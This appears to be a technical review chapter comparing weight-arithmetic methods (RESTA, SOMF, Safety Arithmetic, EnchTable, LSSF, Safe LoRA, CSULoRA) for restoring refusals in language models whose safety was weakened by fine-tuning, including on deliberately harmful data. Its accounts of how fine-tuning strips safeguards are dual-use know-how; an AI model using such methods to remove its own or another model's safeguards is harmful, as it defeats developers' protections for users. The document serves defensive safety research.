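Reasoning models are trained to write out many intermediate steps before answering, and this training can weaken refusals. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026), fine-tuning two Qwen2.5-Instruct models on 10,000 harmless examples of mathematics, code and general reasoning made them less safe while largely preserving their scores on reasoning tests. *Safety Tax* (2025) found that later safety training could restore refusals in reasoning models but reduced their reasoning accuracy. A vector that restored refusals without reducing that accuracy would be especially useful for these models.

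But part of the problem may lie outside the weights. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) gave harmful requests to four sizes of Qwen3, a model whose reasoning users can switch on or off. Switching it on raised the share of unsafe final answers from 31.7% to 40.8% in the 1.7-billion-weight model and from 18.3% to 20.0% in the 8-billion-weight model. The weights were the same in both modes, so the shift in weights that RESTA uses to explain lost safety cannot explain the difference. A safety vector might still make the model safer in both modes, but a developer would need to test each mode separately.

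Latif and colleagues also compared two versions of OLMo 3 7B built from the same base model, one trained to reason at length and one trained as an ordinary assistant. The reasoning version gave unsafe answers to 7.6% of the requests in one test and 15.3% in another, compared with 3.9% and 9.8% for the assistant. The two versions differ in their training data and objectives, so the gap may not be due to reasoning alone. A model can also give harmful instructions in its visible reasoning and then refuse in its final answer, so evaluating only the final answer would overstate the success of any repair. Latif and colleagues restored safety by training the model further and did not test a safety vector.

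*ReasonAny* (2026) reports the closest experiment to RESTA on a reasoning model, merging a safety-trained model with a 14-billion-weight reasoning model from DeepSeek. The reasoning model solved 86.4% of the GSM8K problems, but plain linear merging reduced this to 50.6%. A more selective merging method kept it at 85.4%. Linear merging averages the weights, which shrinks the changes that taught the model to reason. RESTA would not shrink those changes, so it might lower the score less.

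But those changes can be very small, as Yuan and colleagues found for reinforcement learning. Even at half strength, a safety vector made by supervised training could be many times longer than the update from reasoning training. A coefficient that worked on Llama 2 would therefore be a poor starting point for such a model.

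## Separating the safety part of the vector from the rest

RESTA, which adds a whole safety vector to a fine-tuned model, often restores refusals but can also undo much of the skill gained from fine-tuning, probably because the vector contains more than refusal. Training the unaligned counterpart on harmful questions with compliant answers changes its weights to make those particular answers more likely. Some of these changes weaken refusals, but others teach the counterpart the answers' length, tone, layout and subject matter. Subtracting the counterpart's weights to get the safety vector reverses all of these changes. If the counterpart has learned to write short, plain paragraphs, adding the vector makes other models less likely to write them.

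Helpfulness cancels out of the difference only if the counterpart is exactly as helpful as the aligned model. If the harmful training made the counterpart worse at following instructions, the difference also contains some instruction-following. Other changes are closer to noise, since they depend on the order of the examples or on when training stopped.

An experiment by Wu and colleagues suggests how much of a vector is unrelated to refusal. They used the same method to make one vector from an aligned Llama 3 and another from its base model. A base model has few refusals to lose, so its vector should mostly contain the other effects of training on harmful answers. They added each vector to a code model that gave unsafe answers to 80.2% of harmful questions. The vector from the aligned model reduced this to 2.9%, and the one from the base model only to 72.7%. Both lowered the model's scores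 on programming tests by a few points, so the parts of a vector unrelated to refusal can make a model worse at programming without making it much safer.

*LSSF* found a much larger drop in other scores. It made its vector the opposite way, by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) and subtracting the original model's weights. Adding all of this vector to the original gives the newly trained model. Its safety score on AdvBench rose from 87% to 98%, and its knowledge (MMLU) and mathematics (GSM8K) scores hardly changed. But its score fell from 81.7% to 35.0% on IFEval, which tests instruction following, and from 68.3% to 20.0% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. A model that had lost its ability to reason would probably have done worse on GSM8K too, so the problem may be in how the model writes its answers, although the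 paper doesn't examine them.

### Learning which changes to keep

One remedy avoids making a safety vector at all. Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *A safety realignment framework via subspace-oriented model fusion for large language models*, start from an aligned model and one or more models fine-tuned from it. Their method, SOMF, deletes the parts of the fine-tuning update that seem to damage safety. For a single fine-tuned model, and with a scaling coefficient of 1, the result is

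repaired model = aligned model + mask × (fine-tuned model − aligned model).

The mask holds one number between 0 and 1 for every weight in the update. A 1 keeps the fine-tuned value and a 0 restores the aligned value. If the aligned weights are (1.2, 1.7) and the fine-tuned weights are (1.44, 1.92), the mask (1, 0) gives (1.44, 1.7).

Yi and colleagues find the mask by training. They give each position an adjustable number w, and the probability of keeping the change at that position is 1/(1 + e^−w). They draw a mask from these probabilities, apply it to the updates of all the fine-tuned models, and merge the results with the aligned model. They then use DPO on pairs of safe and unsafe answers to adjust the w's, keeping all model weights fixed. They repeat these steps with new pairs.

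Drawing strict zeros and ones would stop this from working, because a small change in w usually leaves a drawn 0 or 1 as it was and so gives the training nothing to follow. Yi and colleagues replace the draw with a smooth version. Their formula simplifies to

m = σ((w + ln(u/(1 − u)))/τ),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), u is a random number between 0 and 1, and τ is a temperature. With w = 1 and u = 0.5, the logarithm is zero, so m is 0.73 at a temperature of 1 and above 0.9999 at a temperature of 0.1. Lower temperatures thus push the mask towards zeros and ones. One version of SOMF uses these continuous values, and another rounds them, with values above 0.5 becoming 1. (The printed formula for rounding has the inequality reversed.)

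SOMF needs preference pairs and a training run that adjusts one number for each entry in the update. A developer would have to train a new mask for each fine-tuned model or group of models, but can reuse a RESTA vector.

The main tests used WizardLM-7B-Uncensored, a model whose training data excluded refusals and moralising. Yi and colleagues first aligned it with DPO and then fine-tuned separate copies on different tasks. GPT-3.5 compared each model's answers to harmful questions with those of the original, unaligned model. The safety score is the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses, and it can't be converted into an unsafe rate. For example, a score of 40 could mean 70% wins and 30% losses.

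Yi and colleagues compare merging with and without the mask, but they don't report removing each part of SOMF in turn to see what it contributes. They used several standard methods to merge four models fine-tuned on Chinese, Hindi, English and mathematics. The table gives safety scores on CATQA.

| Merging method | No mask | Continuous mask | Binary mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight averaging | 38.5 | 76.9 | 82.6 |
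| Task arithmetic | 56.9 | 76.9 | 81.7 |
| TIES | 50.5 | 81.1 | 79.1 |
| DARE | 33.0 | 69.7 | 77.1 |

TIES deletes small changes and resolves sign disagreements before merging. The merging method made a large difference without a mask but a much smaller difference with one, so the mask accounts for most of the improvement. Scores on the four tasks changed by less than 4 points, but even that can be a serious loss for models this weak. With weight averaging, the binary mask lowered the mathematics score from 11.3% to 8.2%, slightly below the aligned model's score of 8.7% before any fine-tuning.

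Training only the mask protected the code model's programming skill but appears to have limited how much safety the training could restore. Yi and colleagues compared it with applying DPO directly to the code model, which raised the model's CATQA score from 44.9 to 75.9 but reduced its HumanEval programming score from 12.8% to 2.7%. With the continuous mask, the model scored 78.9 on CATQA and 12.3% on HumanEval. Direct DPO did better on BeaverTails, another set of harmful questions, scoring 49.0 against 33.1 with the mask.

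It is less clear that the masks locate safety. If they only removed damage, the repaired models should be at most about as safe as the aligned model. In tests on TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-weight model, the aligned version scored 33.8 on CATQA, while the repaired models averaged 46.5 with the continuous mask and 43.5 with the binary one. Choosing among millions of old and new values can evidently make a model safer than its aligned version. Yi and colleagues infer from the masks that safety-related weights are more common in early layers. But a mask trained on safety data might delete a change because doing so happens to improve safety, even if the change hadn't damaged an existing safeguard.

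### Trimming the vector and steering activations

*Safety Arithmetic* (Hazra, Layek and colleagues, 2024) still uses the unaligned counterpart, but only the largest weight changes from it. It then adds a second correction while the model is running. The method can be applied to an aligned model, a model fine-tuned from one, or a model in which someone has edited a particular fact.

For the first step, they train an unaligned counterpart on the questions and harmful answers in NicheHazardQA, a set of about 388 unethical questions. Subtracting the aligned model gives a harm vector, which is a safety vector with its sign reversed. They keep the 10% of entries with the largest absolute values, set the rest to zero, and subtract the result from the target model, using a scaling coefficient between 2 and 3:

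repaired weights = target weights − coefficient × trimmed harm vector.

The second step changes activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next as the model processes a particular text. Hazra and colleagues take about 30 harmful questions and pair each with a harmful answer and a safe one. They run both versions through the model with the repaired weights and record the activations of every layer at the last token. For each question, they subtract the activations for the harmful answer from those for the safe one. They then find the single direction h, of fixed length, that makes the average of

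(h · (safe activations − harmful activations))²

as large as possible. This is the first principal component of the differences. The expression is the same for h and −h because of the square, so the sign has to be chosen separately to make the direction point towards the safe answers.

Whenever the model processes a prompt, the method adds 0.12 times this direction to the activations at every layer and token, then rescales the activations to their previous length. This requires no training, but anyone who runs the model needs the activation vector and software that can add it, as well as the weights.

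Hazra and colleagues tested the two steps separately. The table shows the percentage of AdvBench requests for which GPT-4 judged the answer harmful. The last three models were fine-tuned for mathematics or code.

| Model | Original | Weights only | Activations only | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 19.8 | 12.9 | 14.6 | 6.2 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 61.0 | 39.8 | 44.2 | 24.2 |
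| WizardMath | 79.6 | 51.4 | 79.6 | 37.7 |
| LlamaMath | 56.7 | 20.0 | 49.8 | 15.6 |
| EvolCodeAlpaca | 92.2 | 62.1 | 88.1 | 51.5 |

For the two aligned models, the two steps worked about equally well on their own. For the three fine-tuned models, the weight step alone lowered the average unsafe rate from 76% to 44%, while the activation step alone lowered it only to 73%. Using both steps lowered it to 35%.

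Changing WizardMath's activations had no effect on its unsafe rate until its weights had been repaired. Perhaps steering can strengthen only refusals that a model can still produce, and fine-tuning had left WizardMath with too few. The steering direction may also be better in the full method because it is computed after the weights are repaired. But steering alone worked well for LlamaMath on DangerousQA, where it reduced the unsafe rate from 27.0% to 8.5%, compared with 12.0% for the weight step.

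Trimming helped some models but not others. Subtracting the whole harm vector left Llama 2 slightly less safe than before, at 21.7%, whereas subtracting the trimmed one reduced the rate to 12.9%. For LlamaMath, the rate was 36.0% with the whole vector and 20.0% with the trimmed one. The whole vector did marginally better for WizardMath and EvolCodeAlpaca. Hazra and colleagues don't report the coefficients for each run, so some of these differences could be due to the strength of the subtraction. MMLU scores fell markedly as they kept more of the vector, and they chose to keep 10% as a compromise.

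Applying both steps reduced the models' abilities only slightly. Llama 2's MMLU score fell from 46.9% to 45.6%, and WizardMath's GSM8K score fell from 82.0% to 81.0%. Hazra and colleagues also measured over-refusal with XSTest, which contains harmless requests that sound dangerous. Llama 2 refused 17.8% of these before the repair and 8.7% afterwards, and WizardMath went from 6.1% to 2.6%. Mistral's rate rose slightly, from 5.2% to 5.7%. So the repair did not simply make the models refuse more of everything. Over-refusal was reported only for the two steps together, so it is unclear which one caused the improvement.

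One method for edited models subtracts the harm vector only in the edited layer and the layers directly before and after it. In a test on Llama 2, edits that contained nothing harmful had raised the model's unsafe rate on AdvBench to 25.2%. This subtraction alone lowered the rate to 12.3%, about the same level that subtracting the vector throughout the network had achieved for the unedited model. Applying a safety vector in a few layers may sometimes be enough, at least when the damage is local.

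### Training the vector in a linearised network

Trimming is meant to clean up an existing vector, whereas EnchTable, a method by Wu and colleagues, is meant to produce a cleaner one by changing how the unaligned counterpart is trained.

The idea comes from work on the neural tangent kernel. A network's output depends on its weights in a complicated, curved way, much as the height of a hillside depends on where one stands. Close to a given spot, a flat surface that touches the hill is a good substitute for the hill itself. For a network, the equivalent is

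f(x; θ*) ≈ f(x; θ) + (θ* − θ) · ∇f(x; θ).

Here θ stands for the starting weights and θ* for the new ones. The gradient ∇f(x; θ) describes how much the output for prompt x changes when each weight changes slightly. The output still depends on the prompt in a complicated way, but it now changes in proportion to any change in the weights.

Linearizing a network makes the effects of different weight changes add up. Suppose a network's output is the product of two weights, both 1 at the start. Raising only the first by 0.5 raises the output by 0.5, and raising only the second by 0.4 raises it by 0.4. Doing both gives 1.5 × 1.4 = 2.1, an increase of 1.1 instead of 0.9. The extra 0.2 comes from an interaction between the two changes. In the linear version, the output is 1.9, with no interaction. If one change adds programming skill and the other restores refusal, the interaction could cause damage.

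The kernel measures how much training on one prompt affects the model's output for another. For prompts x and x′, it is the product ∇f(x; θ) · ∇f(x′; θ). If this is close to zero for a harmful request and a programming problem, a small training step on the request hardly changes the output for the problem. Linearity prevents weight changes from interacting, but it doesn't make the kernel zero, so training on refusal may still affect programming. EnchTable also adds the finished vector to an ordinary, nonlinear network, where the linear approximation holds only for small weight changes. Experiments are needed to tell whether the vector works better there.

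Wu and colleagues start with an aligned model that has the same architecture as the fine-tuned one. They replace its output with the linear approximation and train it on 1,000 harmful questions and answers. They then subtract the resulting weights from the aligned model's original weights to get the safety vector. They need to do this only once per architecture.

The vector's effect depends on how long the counterpart is trained. With too few steps, the vector lowered a code model's programming scores without making it much safer. With too many, the programming scores did not drop much but the safety gain shrank, probably because the counterpart had overfitted to its harmful examples.

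Before adding the vector, Wu and colleagues scale it twice. They first set its overall strength in proportion to the size of the fine-tuning update, which they measure from the weights before downstream training:

coefficient = β × length of fine-tuning update ÷ length of safety vector.

With the default β of 0.1, the scaled vector is a tenth as long as the update. The second scaling differs by layer. For each layer, the method splits both the safety vector and the update into singular vectors, keeps the leading half of each set, and calculates an interference score s from how much the two halves overlap. It then multiplies that layer of the safety vector by e^−s.

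The score is easiest to follow when each side has only one piece. Let a be the overlap between their output directions, from 0 for perpendicular to 1 for identical, and let b be the overlap between their input directions. If the pieces have sizes p and q, and the formula's norm means the sum of absolute entries, the score reduces to

s = a × b × (p + q).

With a = 0.5, b = 0.4, p = 1 and q = 2, s is 0.6, so the layer keeps e^−0.6, or about 55%, of its safety vector. If the two pieces read entirely different inputs or write to entirely different outputs, s is zero and the layer keeps the whole vector.

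Wu and colleagues tested the two parts of EnchTable on the code model, changing only the model's attention layers, which combine information from different tokens.

| Version | Unsafe rate | Programming score |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, no repair | 80.2% | 67.4 |
| Linearised training, no scaling | 80.6% | 67.4 |
| Ordinary training, with scaling | 63.7% | 57.7 |
| Linearised training, with scaling | 2.9% | 63.2 |

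The model needed both parts. Wu and colleagues introduced scaling to stop an overly large safety vector from interfering with the task, but the second row suggests that the vector was too small before scaling. Without scaling, it had almost no effect on safety and left both programming scores unchanged. The interference score can only shrink a vector, so the length rule must have enlarged it. No version uses the length rule without the interference score, so the experiment does not show whether shrinking the vector in overlapping layers helps.

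Linearised training also isn't always necessary. RESTA reduced the same code model's unsafe answers to 2.0% with a programming score of 61.6, close to EnchTable's result. EnchTable had a much clearer advantage on the medical model, which became less safe when Wu and colleagues applied RESTA. When it changed only the attention layers, EnchTable lowered the model's unsafe rate from 8.3% to 0.3%, while the model's score on medical exam questions fell by less than 4 points.

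Wu and colleagues also tried changing only the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. To save memory, they left out the first 12 and last 12 layers. This gave the code model an unsafe rate of 1.9% and a programming score of 64.4, both better than when they changed the attention layers. Changing both kinds of layer gave an unsafe rate of 4.6% and a programming score of 64.7.

The method is sensitive to β. The code model's unsafe rate was lower than the original aligned model's only when β was between about 0.10 and 0.14. The reviewers who accepted the paper for the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy were also concerned that tuning such settings could require substantial extra computation.

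### Keeping only the low-rank part

*LSSF* cleans the vector by projection. The paper claims that the safety-related part of the vector lies in a small number of directions in each weight matrix, and that the remainder suppresses general ability. The inputs are a fine-tuned model, the aligned model it came from, and an unaligned counterpart trained on 500 harmful questions and answers. The method also uses 128 harmful questions as calibration data, together with the aligned model's own refusals. For each weight matrix, it proceeds as follows:

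1. Run the calibration text through the aligned model and record the matrix's outputs.
2. Standardise the outputs and find their singular vectors. The leading ones are the directions in which the outputs vary most on this text.
3. Decide how many of these directions to keep.
4. Project the safety vector onto them, strengthen the leading directions, and add the result to the fine-tuned model.

Only making the unaligned counterpart requires training. The output is an ordinary set of weights, and the counterpart and chosen directions can be reused for other models fine-tuned from the same aligned model.

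The method uses an entropy measure to choose the number of directions, or rank. Each direction's share p of the variation is its squared singular value divided by the sum of all the squares, and its contribution to the entropy is −p ln p. The method adds up these contributions, starting with the largest singular value, and stops when the running total exceeds a chosen fraction η (eta) of the total entropy.

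Suppose a matrix has three outputs and the singular values on the calibration text are 3, 2 and 1. Their squares, 9, 4 and 1, add up to 14.

| Direction | Share p | Entropy −p ln p | Running share of entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.643 | 0.284 | 34% |
| 2 | 0.286 | 0.358 | 77% |
| 3 | 0.071 | 0.188 | 100% |

The method keeps two directions when η is 0.7 and all three when η is 0.9, so at 0.9 the projection removes nothing. A rule based on each direction's share of the variation would keep only two at 0.9, since the first two account for 93%. Under the entropy rule, a dominant direction adds relatively little to the total, because −p ln p approaches zero as p approaches 1.

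To keep the projection simple, let the three directions coincide with the three outputs. Let the safety vector for this matrix have the rows

(0.4, −0.2), (0.1, 0.3), (0.5, 0.6).

Projecting the matrix of weight changes onto the first two directions keeps its first two rows and replaces the third with (0, 0), even though the third row contains the largest changes. In a real model, each direction mixes many outputs, so the projection changes every row instead of setting some of them to zero.

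The last part of step 4 gives the first direction an extra weight, which decreases to 1 for the last direction kept. The formula applies this weight twice, so a weight of 1.5 on the first direction multiplies the part of the vector along that direction by 2.25. In the example, the first row becomes (0.9, −0.45) and the second stays at (0.1, 0.3). The operation is then not a pure projection, because it enlarges some parts of the vector and removes others.

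The clearest ablation compares the whole vector with the projected one, using the jailbreak-resistant version of Llama 3.1 described above. Adding either one raised the AdvBench score to 98%. The model scored 20.0% on BIG-Bench Hard and 35.0% on IFEval with the whole vector, but 68.5% and 81.9% with the projected one, about the same as the original model. When the researchers made the vector with LoRA instead of full fine-tuning, projection again prevented almost all of the drop in scores. So most of the damage came from parts of the vector that this model didn't need for safety.

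This is strong evidence for cleaning that vector, but not for the way the directions were chosen. The paper compares projection with DARE, which recovered little of the lost ability, but DARE is designed to keep the vector's overall effect. The researchers didn't try adding the whole vector at a lower strength, or projecting it onto the same number of random directions. Either might also have protected the model's abilities, and comparing their safety scores would show whether choosing those particular directions made a difference.

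Other ablations tested how much of the vector a repair needs. On a medical question-answering task, safety rose with η and came close to its maximum above 0.8, with little loss of answer quality. At an η of 0.5 the repair was weaker, but raising the weight on the leading direction above 2.5 made up for it. A calibration set of 32 questions gave the same safety as one of 128, but with only 16 the accuracy of a fine-tuned text classifier fell from 64% to 54%. The number of directions kept varied widely between matrices. At an η of 0.9, the shares kept for two attention matrices in the same layer differed by more than 30%.

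In the repair experiments, Llama 3.1 fine-tuned to classify news stories refused only 4% of AdvBench requests. After the repair it refused all of them, and its classification accuracy fell only from 86% to 85%. But the conditions were favourable. The harmful examples mixed into the fine-tuning data came from PKU-SafeRLHF, the same collection used to train the unaligned counterpart, so the vector was reversing damage from data very similar to its own. Fine-tuning on harmless data may weaken refusals in other ways, and the experiments don't test whether the vector would repair them equally well. They also don't measure over-refusal.

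The paper argues mathematically that the chosen directions contain safety and leave out whatever suppresses general ability. It relies on a standard theorem that a matrix's leading singular vectors give its best approximation for a given rank, but the theorem doesn't establish what those directions do. The paper assumes, without showing it, that the part of the vector that suppresses general ability will not be prominent in the outputs. The calibration text consists entirely of harmful questions and refusals, with no harmless conversations for comparison, so the leading directions could also reflect grammar, politeness or anything else the layer handles when the model writes a refusal in English.

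## Projecting the fine-tuning update onto alignment directions

Adding a safety vector leaves the fine-tuning update in place and is meant to outweigh the harm in it. The alternative is to edit the update itself. SOMF does this with a mask that has to be trained separately. *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method that takes much less compute. It uses only the weights of the base and aligned models, with no data or training.

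Projection methods compare the fine-tuning update with the chat vector. They are based on the hypothesis that an update damages refusals when it strays from the directions in which alignment training changed the model. Where the update strays too far, these methods try to keep only the part along those directions.

### Safe LoRA step by step

The method handles each weight matrix that LoRA has changed separately:

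1. Subtract the base model's matrix from the aligned model's. The difference, V, is this matrix's share of the chat vector.
2. Build a square matrix C from V and multiply the LoRA update ΔW by it, which gives CΔW.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity of ΔW and CΔW. It is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.
4. If the similarity is below a threshold τ (tau), replace ΔW with CΔW. Otherwise, leave the update alone.

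Hsu and colleagues applied LoRA to two attention matrices in each of Llama 2's 32 layers, which gives 64 updates to check. The paper calls each of these matrices a layer. Every update also carries some of the new skill, so they use the threshold to avoid projecting more updates than necessary. A developer can also choose a fixed number of matrices to project, starting with those with the lowest similarity.

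The multiplication is quick because a LoRA update is the product BA of two thin matrices. Djuhera and colleagues point out that, since C(BA) = (CB)A, the software only has to multiply C by B.

### What the multiplication does

Hsu and colleagues give two formulas for C. The exact one is

V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

where Vᵀ is V with its rows and columns swapped. This is the standard matrix for projecting onto the space that V's columns span. But if V is square and invertible, its columns span the whole space, and there is nothing to remove:

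V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ = V V⁻¹ (Vᵀ)⁻¹ Vᵀ = I.

I is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. The similarity is then exactly 1, so no threshold below 1 would trigger a projection. The two attention matrices in Llama 2 7B are square, with 4,096 rows and columns, and the difference between two trained matrices of this kind will almost always be invertible. In exact arithmetic, the method should therefore have no effect on this model.

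In practice, the exact formula reduced the harmfulness of a Llama 2 model trained on harmful examples from 4.66 to 1.18, as rated by GPT-4 on a scale from 1 to 5. The computed matrix therefore can't have been the identity. Rounding errors may be the reason, because VᵀV is very hard to invert accurately when some of V's singular values are tiny. The paper doesn't discuss the problem.

The main experiments use a faster formula,

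C = VVᵀ/‖V‖,

where ‖V‖ is the length of V. Computing C this way took 0.009 seconds per matrix, compared with 2.2 seconds for the exact version. Hsu and colleagues call it an approximation, but it isn't a projector. Projecting something a second time changes nothing, whereas multiplying by this C a second time changes the result again.

A small example shows what it does instead. Let V be a diagonal matrix with entries 0.3 and 0.1, and let the update be (1, 1). VVᵀ has the diagonal entries 0.09 and 0.01, and the length of V is √(0.09 + 0.01), or about 0.316. Dividing gives 0.285 and 0.032, so the update becomes

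(0.285, 0.032).

The exact projector would return (1, 1). The faster matrix shortens the update by about 80% and turns it towards the direction in which alignment changed the weights most. In general, this matrix multiplies the update's component along each of V's output directions by σ²/‖V‖, where σ is V's singular value for that direction.

How much the update shrinks depends on the size of V as well as its directions. With entries of 3 and 1 instead of 0.3 and 0.1, C would be ten times as large, and the "projection" would double the length of the update. Real weight differences are small but have thousands of directions, which makes the factors smaller. If V had 4,096 singular values of 0.1 each, its length would be 6.4 and every factor would be 0.01/6.4, or about 0.0016. The update would keep its direction and lose 99.8% of its length. Real singular values are far from equal, but this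 illustration suggests that multiplying by C can nearly delete an update.

All of this follows from the two formulas, although no published paper seems to make the point directly. Researchers still use the faster version. For example, *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies it to Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B after a series of fine-tuning tasks.

### Moving backwards along the chat vector

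The similarity test also gives an update and its reverse the same score, because changing the sign of ΔW changes the sign of CΔW too. Suppose that fine-tuning changed the matrix in the example by −V, which would undo its alignment and restore the base model's weights. The similarity would be 0.96, well above the thresholds that researchers use, so Safe LoRA would leave the update unchanged. The exact projector would also leave it unchanged, because −V lies entirely within the directions of V.

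This conflicts with the assumption behind RESTA, which treats lost safety as a move in the opposite direction to the safety vector. If that assumption is right, and the safety vector lies largely within the directions of the chat vector, projection preserves the harmful part of an update. Safe LoRA could still work if the harmful changes from fine-tuning lie in other directions, or if shrinking an update is enough to restore refusals.

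*AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025) also splits the update in two with a projector, but it treats the part along the alignment directions as a threat to alignment, whereas the previous method keeps that part. It identifies these directions using Fisher information, which measures how strongly small changes to the weights affect the model's loss. During training, it restrains the part of the update along the sensitive directions and treats the rest as the task.

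### Results on harmful and mixed data

Hsu and colleagues tested their method with the harmful instructions that Qi and colleagues had compiled. The unsafe rates below come from a keyword search for refusals, which is an imperfect measure, though GPT-4's harmfulness scores mostly moved in the same direction. For the summarisation task, they fine-tuned models on 1,000 dialogues and their summaries, with or without 100 harmful examples. ROUGE-1 measures how many words a model's summary shares with a reference summary. MT-Bench scores are out of 10.

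| Model and fine-tuning data | Ability: original | Fine-tuned | Safe LoRA | Unsafe: original | Fine-tuned | Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Scored with MT-Bench* | | | | | | |
| Llama 2, harmful only | 6.31 | 4.54 | 6.34 | 3.03% | 95.76% | 3.03% |
| Llama 3, harmful only | 5.18 | 5.85 | 5.05 | 7.27% | 94.85% | 6.36% |
| Llama 2, Alpaca | 6.31 | 5.06 | 5.62 | 3.03% | 86.67% | 6.67% |
| *Scored with ROUGE-1* | | | | | | |
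| Llama 2, summaries and harmful | 34.00 | 50.66 | 49.79 | 3.03% | 45.45% | 8.79% |
| Llama 2, summaries only | 34.00 | 49.57 | 50.96 | 3.03% | 9.70% | 3.94% |
| Llama 3, summaries and harmful | 28.66 | 49.37 | 49.04 | 6.36% | 20.61% | 10.30% |
| Llama 3, summaries only | 28.66 | 49.04 | 47.64 | 6.36% | 7.27% | 6.97% |
| Gemma, summaries and harmful | 32.38 | 49.95 | 46.49 | 2.12% | 93.33% | 32.42% |

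After Llama 2 was trained on harmful data alone, Safe LoRA returned it almost exactly to its original scores, but simply deleting the update would have done the same. Hsu and colleagues projected all 64 matrices in this test, which may have come close to deletion anyway. The Llama 3 result fits this explanation. Harmful training had raised its MT-Bench score from 5.18 to 5.85, and Safe LoRA lowered both the unsafe rate and the MT-Bench score, which fell to 5.05.

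The Alpaca result has the same weakness, because fine-tuning on these ordinary instructions made Llama 2 both less safe and worse at conversation, leaving no MT-Bench gain for Safe LoRA to preserve. The unsafe rate of 86.67% also exaggerates the damage, because GPT-4 gave the same answers an average harmfulness score of only 2.25 out of 5. Safe LoRA reduced that score to 1.09. The paper's comparison of the two formulas gives different Alpaca results for the same method, 1.05 for harmfulness and 6.35 on MT-Bench, without explaining why. Hsu and colleagues left Llama 3 out of this test because fine-tuning at a sensible learning rate had raised its unsafe rate by only about 3%.

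The mixed summarisation task is much more informative, because the model had learned a useful skill. Safe LoRA reduced Llama 2's unsafe rate from 45.45% to 8.79%, recovering 86% of the lost safety. The ROUGE-1 score fell from 50.66 to 49.79, losing about 5% of the gain from fine-tuning. Deleting the whole update would have returned the score to 34. The repaired model was about as safe as one trained on the summaries without the harmful examples.

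Hsu and colleagues used a threshold of 0.35 for this test, so the method changed only seven of the 64 matrices. Surprisingly, these seven account for most of the damage, and the obvious next step would be to find out what was special about them. The paper doesn't report the effect of setting the same seven updates to zero, which would show whether the projection matters or only the choice of matrices. It also doesn't report the effect of changing seven randomly chosen matrices, which would show whether the similarity test picks out the right ones.

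A second set of runs makes the size of the effect less certain. With harmful examples again making up about 10% of the data and seven matrices projected, the unsafe rate was 18.18% before the repair and 12% afterwards. Hsu and colleagues don't comment on the difference from the earlier 45.45%. Safe LoRA reduced the rate from 66.67% to 8.79% when harmful examples made up 30% of the data, and from 80.91% to 10.30% when they made up 50%, with ROUGE-1 scores staying between 48.9 and 49.8. These are strong results, but Hsu and colleagues projected more matrices as the share of harmful data rose, from seven to 18 and then 34. A developer who doesn't know how much of the data is harmful would have to test to find how many matrices to project.

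Other models needed more intervention and recovered less safety. For Llama 3, Hsu and colleagues projected about 35% of the matrices and recovered 72% of the lost safety. For Gemma, the method recovered 67%, but the model still didn't refuse almost a third of the harmful requests and lost a fifth of its gain in ROUGE-1. Projection can also reduce performance when there is little safety to restore. When Llama 3 was trained only on summaries, projection lowered its ROUGE-1 score by 1.4 points and its unsafe rate by just 0.3 points, or about one answer.

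Hsu and colleagues found that mixing ten safety examples into the summarisation data before training worked almost as well as Safe LoRA on Llama 2, with an unsafe rate of 10.30% and a ROUGE-1 score of 50.21. On Llama 3, the ten examples worked slightly better than Safe LoRA, with an unsafe rate of 8.48%. They did little on the much larger Alpaca dataset, where the unsafe rate was still 80%. Safe LoRA's main advantage may be that a developer can apply it after training, to an update someone else has made.

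### Thresholds and true projectors

The same threshold can affect models very differently. Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, fine-tuned two small aligned models on 19,000 examples of instructions with strict requirements, mixed with 1,000 unsafe examples. They then applied Safe LoRA with a threshold of 0.5, the default in its published code. The unsafe rate fell from 48.85% to 4.04% on Gemma 3 4B but rose slightly on Llama 3.2 3B, from 60.58% to 62.12%. A threshold of 0.35 changed only a few matrices and had almost no effect.

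Despite the failure on Llama 3.2, a higher threshold might have worked there. But raising the threshold to 1, the maximum cosine similarity, applies C to almost every matrix, which brings back the problem of losing the new skill. Djuhera and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0 on four models and found that projecting more matrices made all four safer but worse at their tasks.

CSULoRA, the method that Marchenko Breneur and colleagues propose, avoids the algebraic problem by using true projectors. It finds the singular vectors of V and keeps the leading ones, up to 95% of the total squared singular values. Dropping the weakest directions stops the projector from being the identity. The method does this separately for the outputs and the inputs of each matrix, which divides the update into four blocks:

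- the part within the alignment directions for both outputs and inputs,
- the part within them for outputs only,
- the part within them for inputs only,
- the part outside both.

It keeps the first block whole and multiplies each of the others by 1/(1 + λ), where

λ = energy of the block ÷ (energy of the first block + 5% of the total energy).

If the blocks hold 10%, 20%, 20% and 50% of the energy (the sum of the squared entries), the denominator is 10% + 5%, or 15%. For each 20% block, λ is 1.33 and the factor is about 0.43. For the 50% block, λ is 3.33 and the factor is about 0.23. Since λ can't exceed 20, no block shrinks to less than 1/21 of its length. A final step approximates the result with two thin matrices of the original size, so the repaired update is still an ordinary LoRA update.

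CSULoRA lowered the unsafe rate to 1.73% on Llama 3.2 and 1.35% on Gemma 3, slightly below the rates of the original aligned models (2.69% and 2.50%). Fine-tuning had raised Llama 3.2's average IFEval score from 73.6% to 83.0%, and CSULoRA reduced it to 79.2%, removing 40% of the gain. On Gemma 3, the score rose slightly, from 84.4% to 85.8%. These unsafe rates also come from a keyword search, so they may overstate the benefit.

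The formula shrinks a block based on its size relative to the first one, regardless of whether it is harmful. It also keeps the whole first block, including any part that points opposite to the chat vector. Shrinking the entire update by a single factor to the same final length, then comparing safety, would help explain the results.

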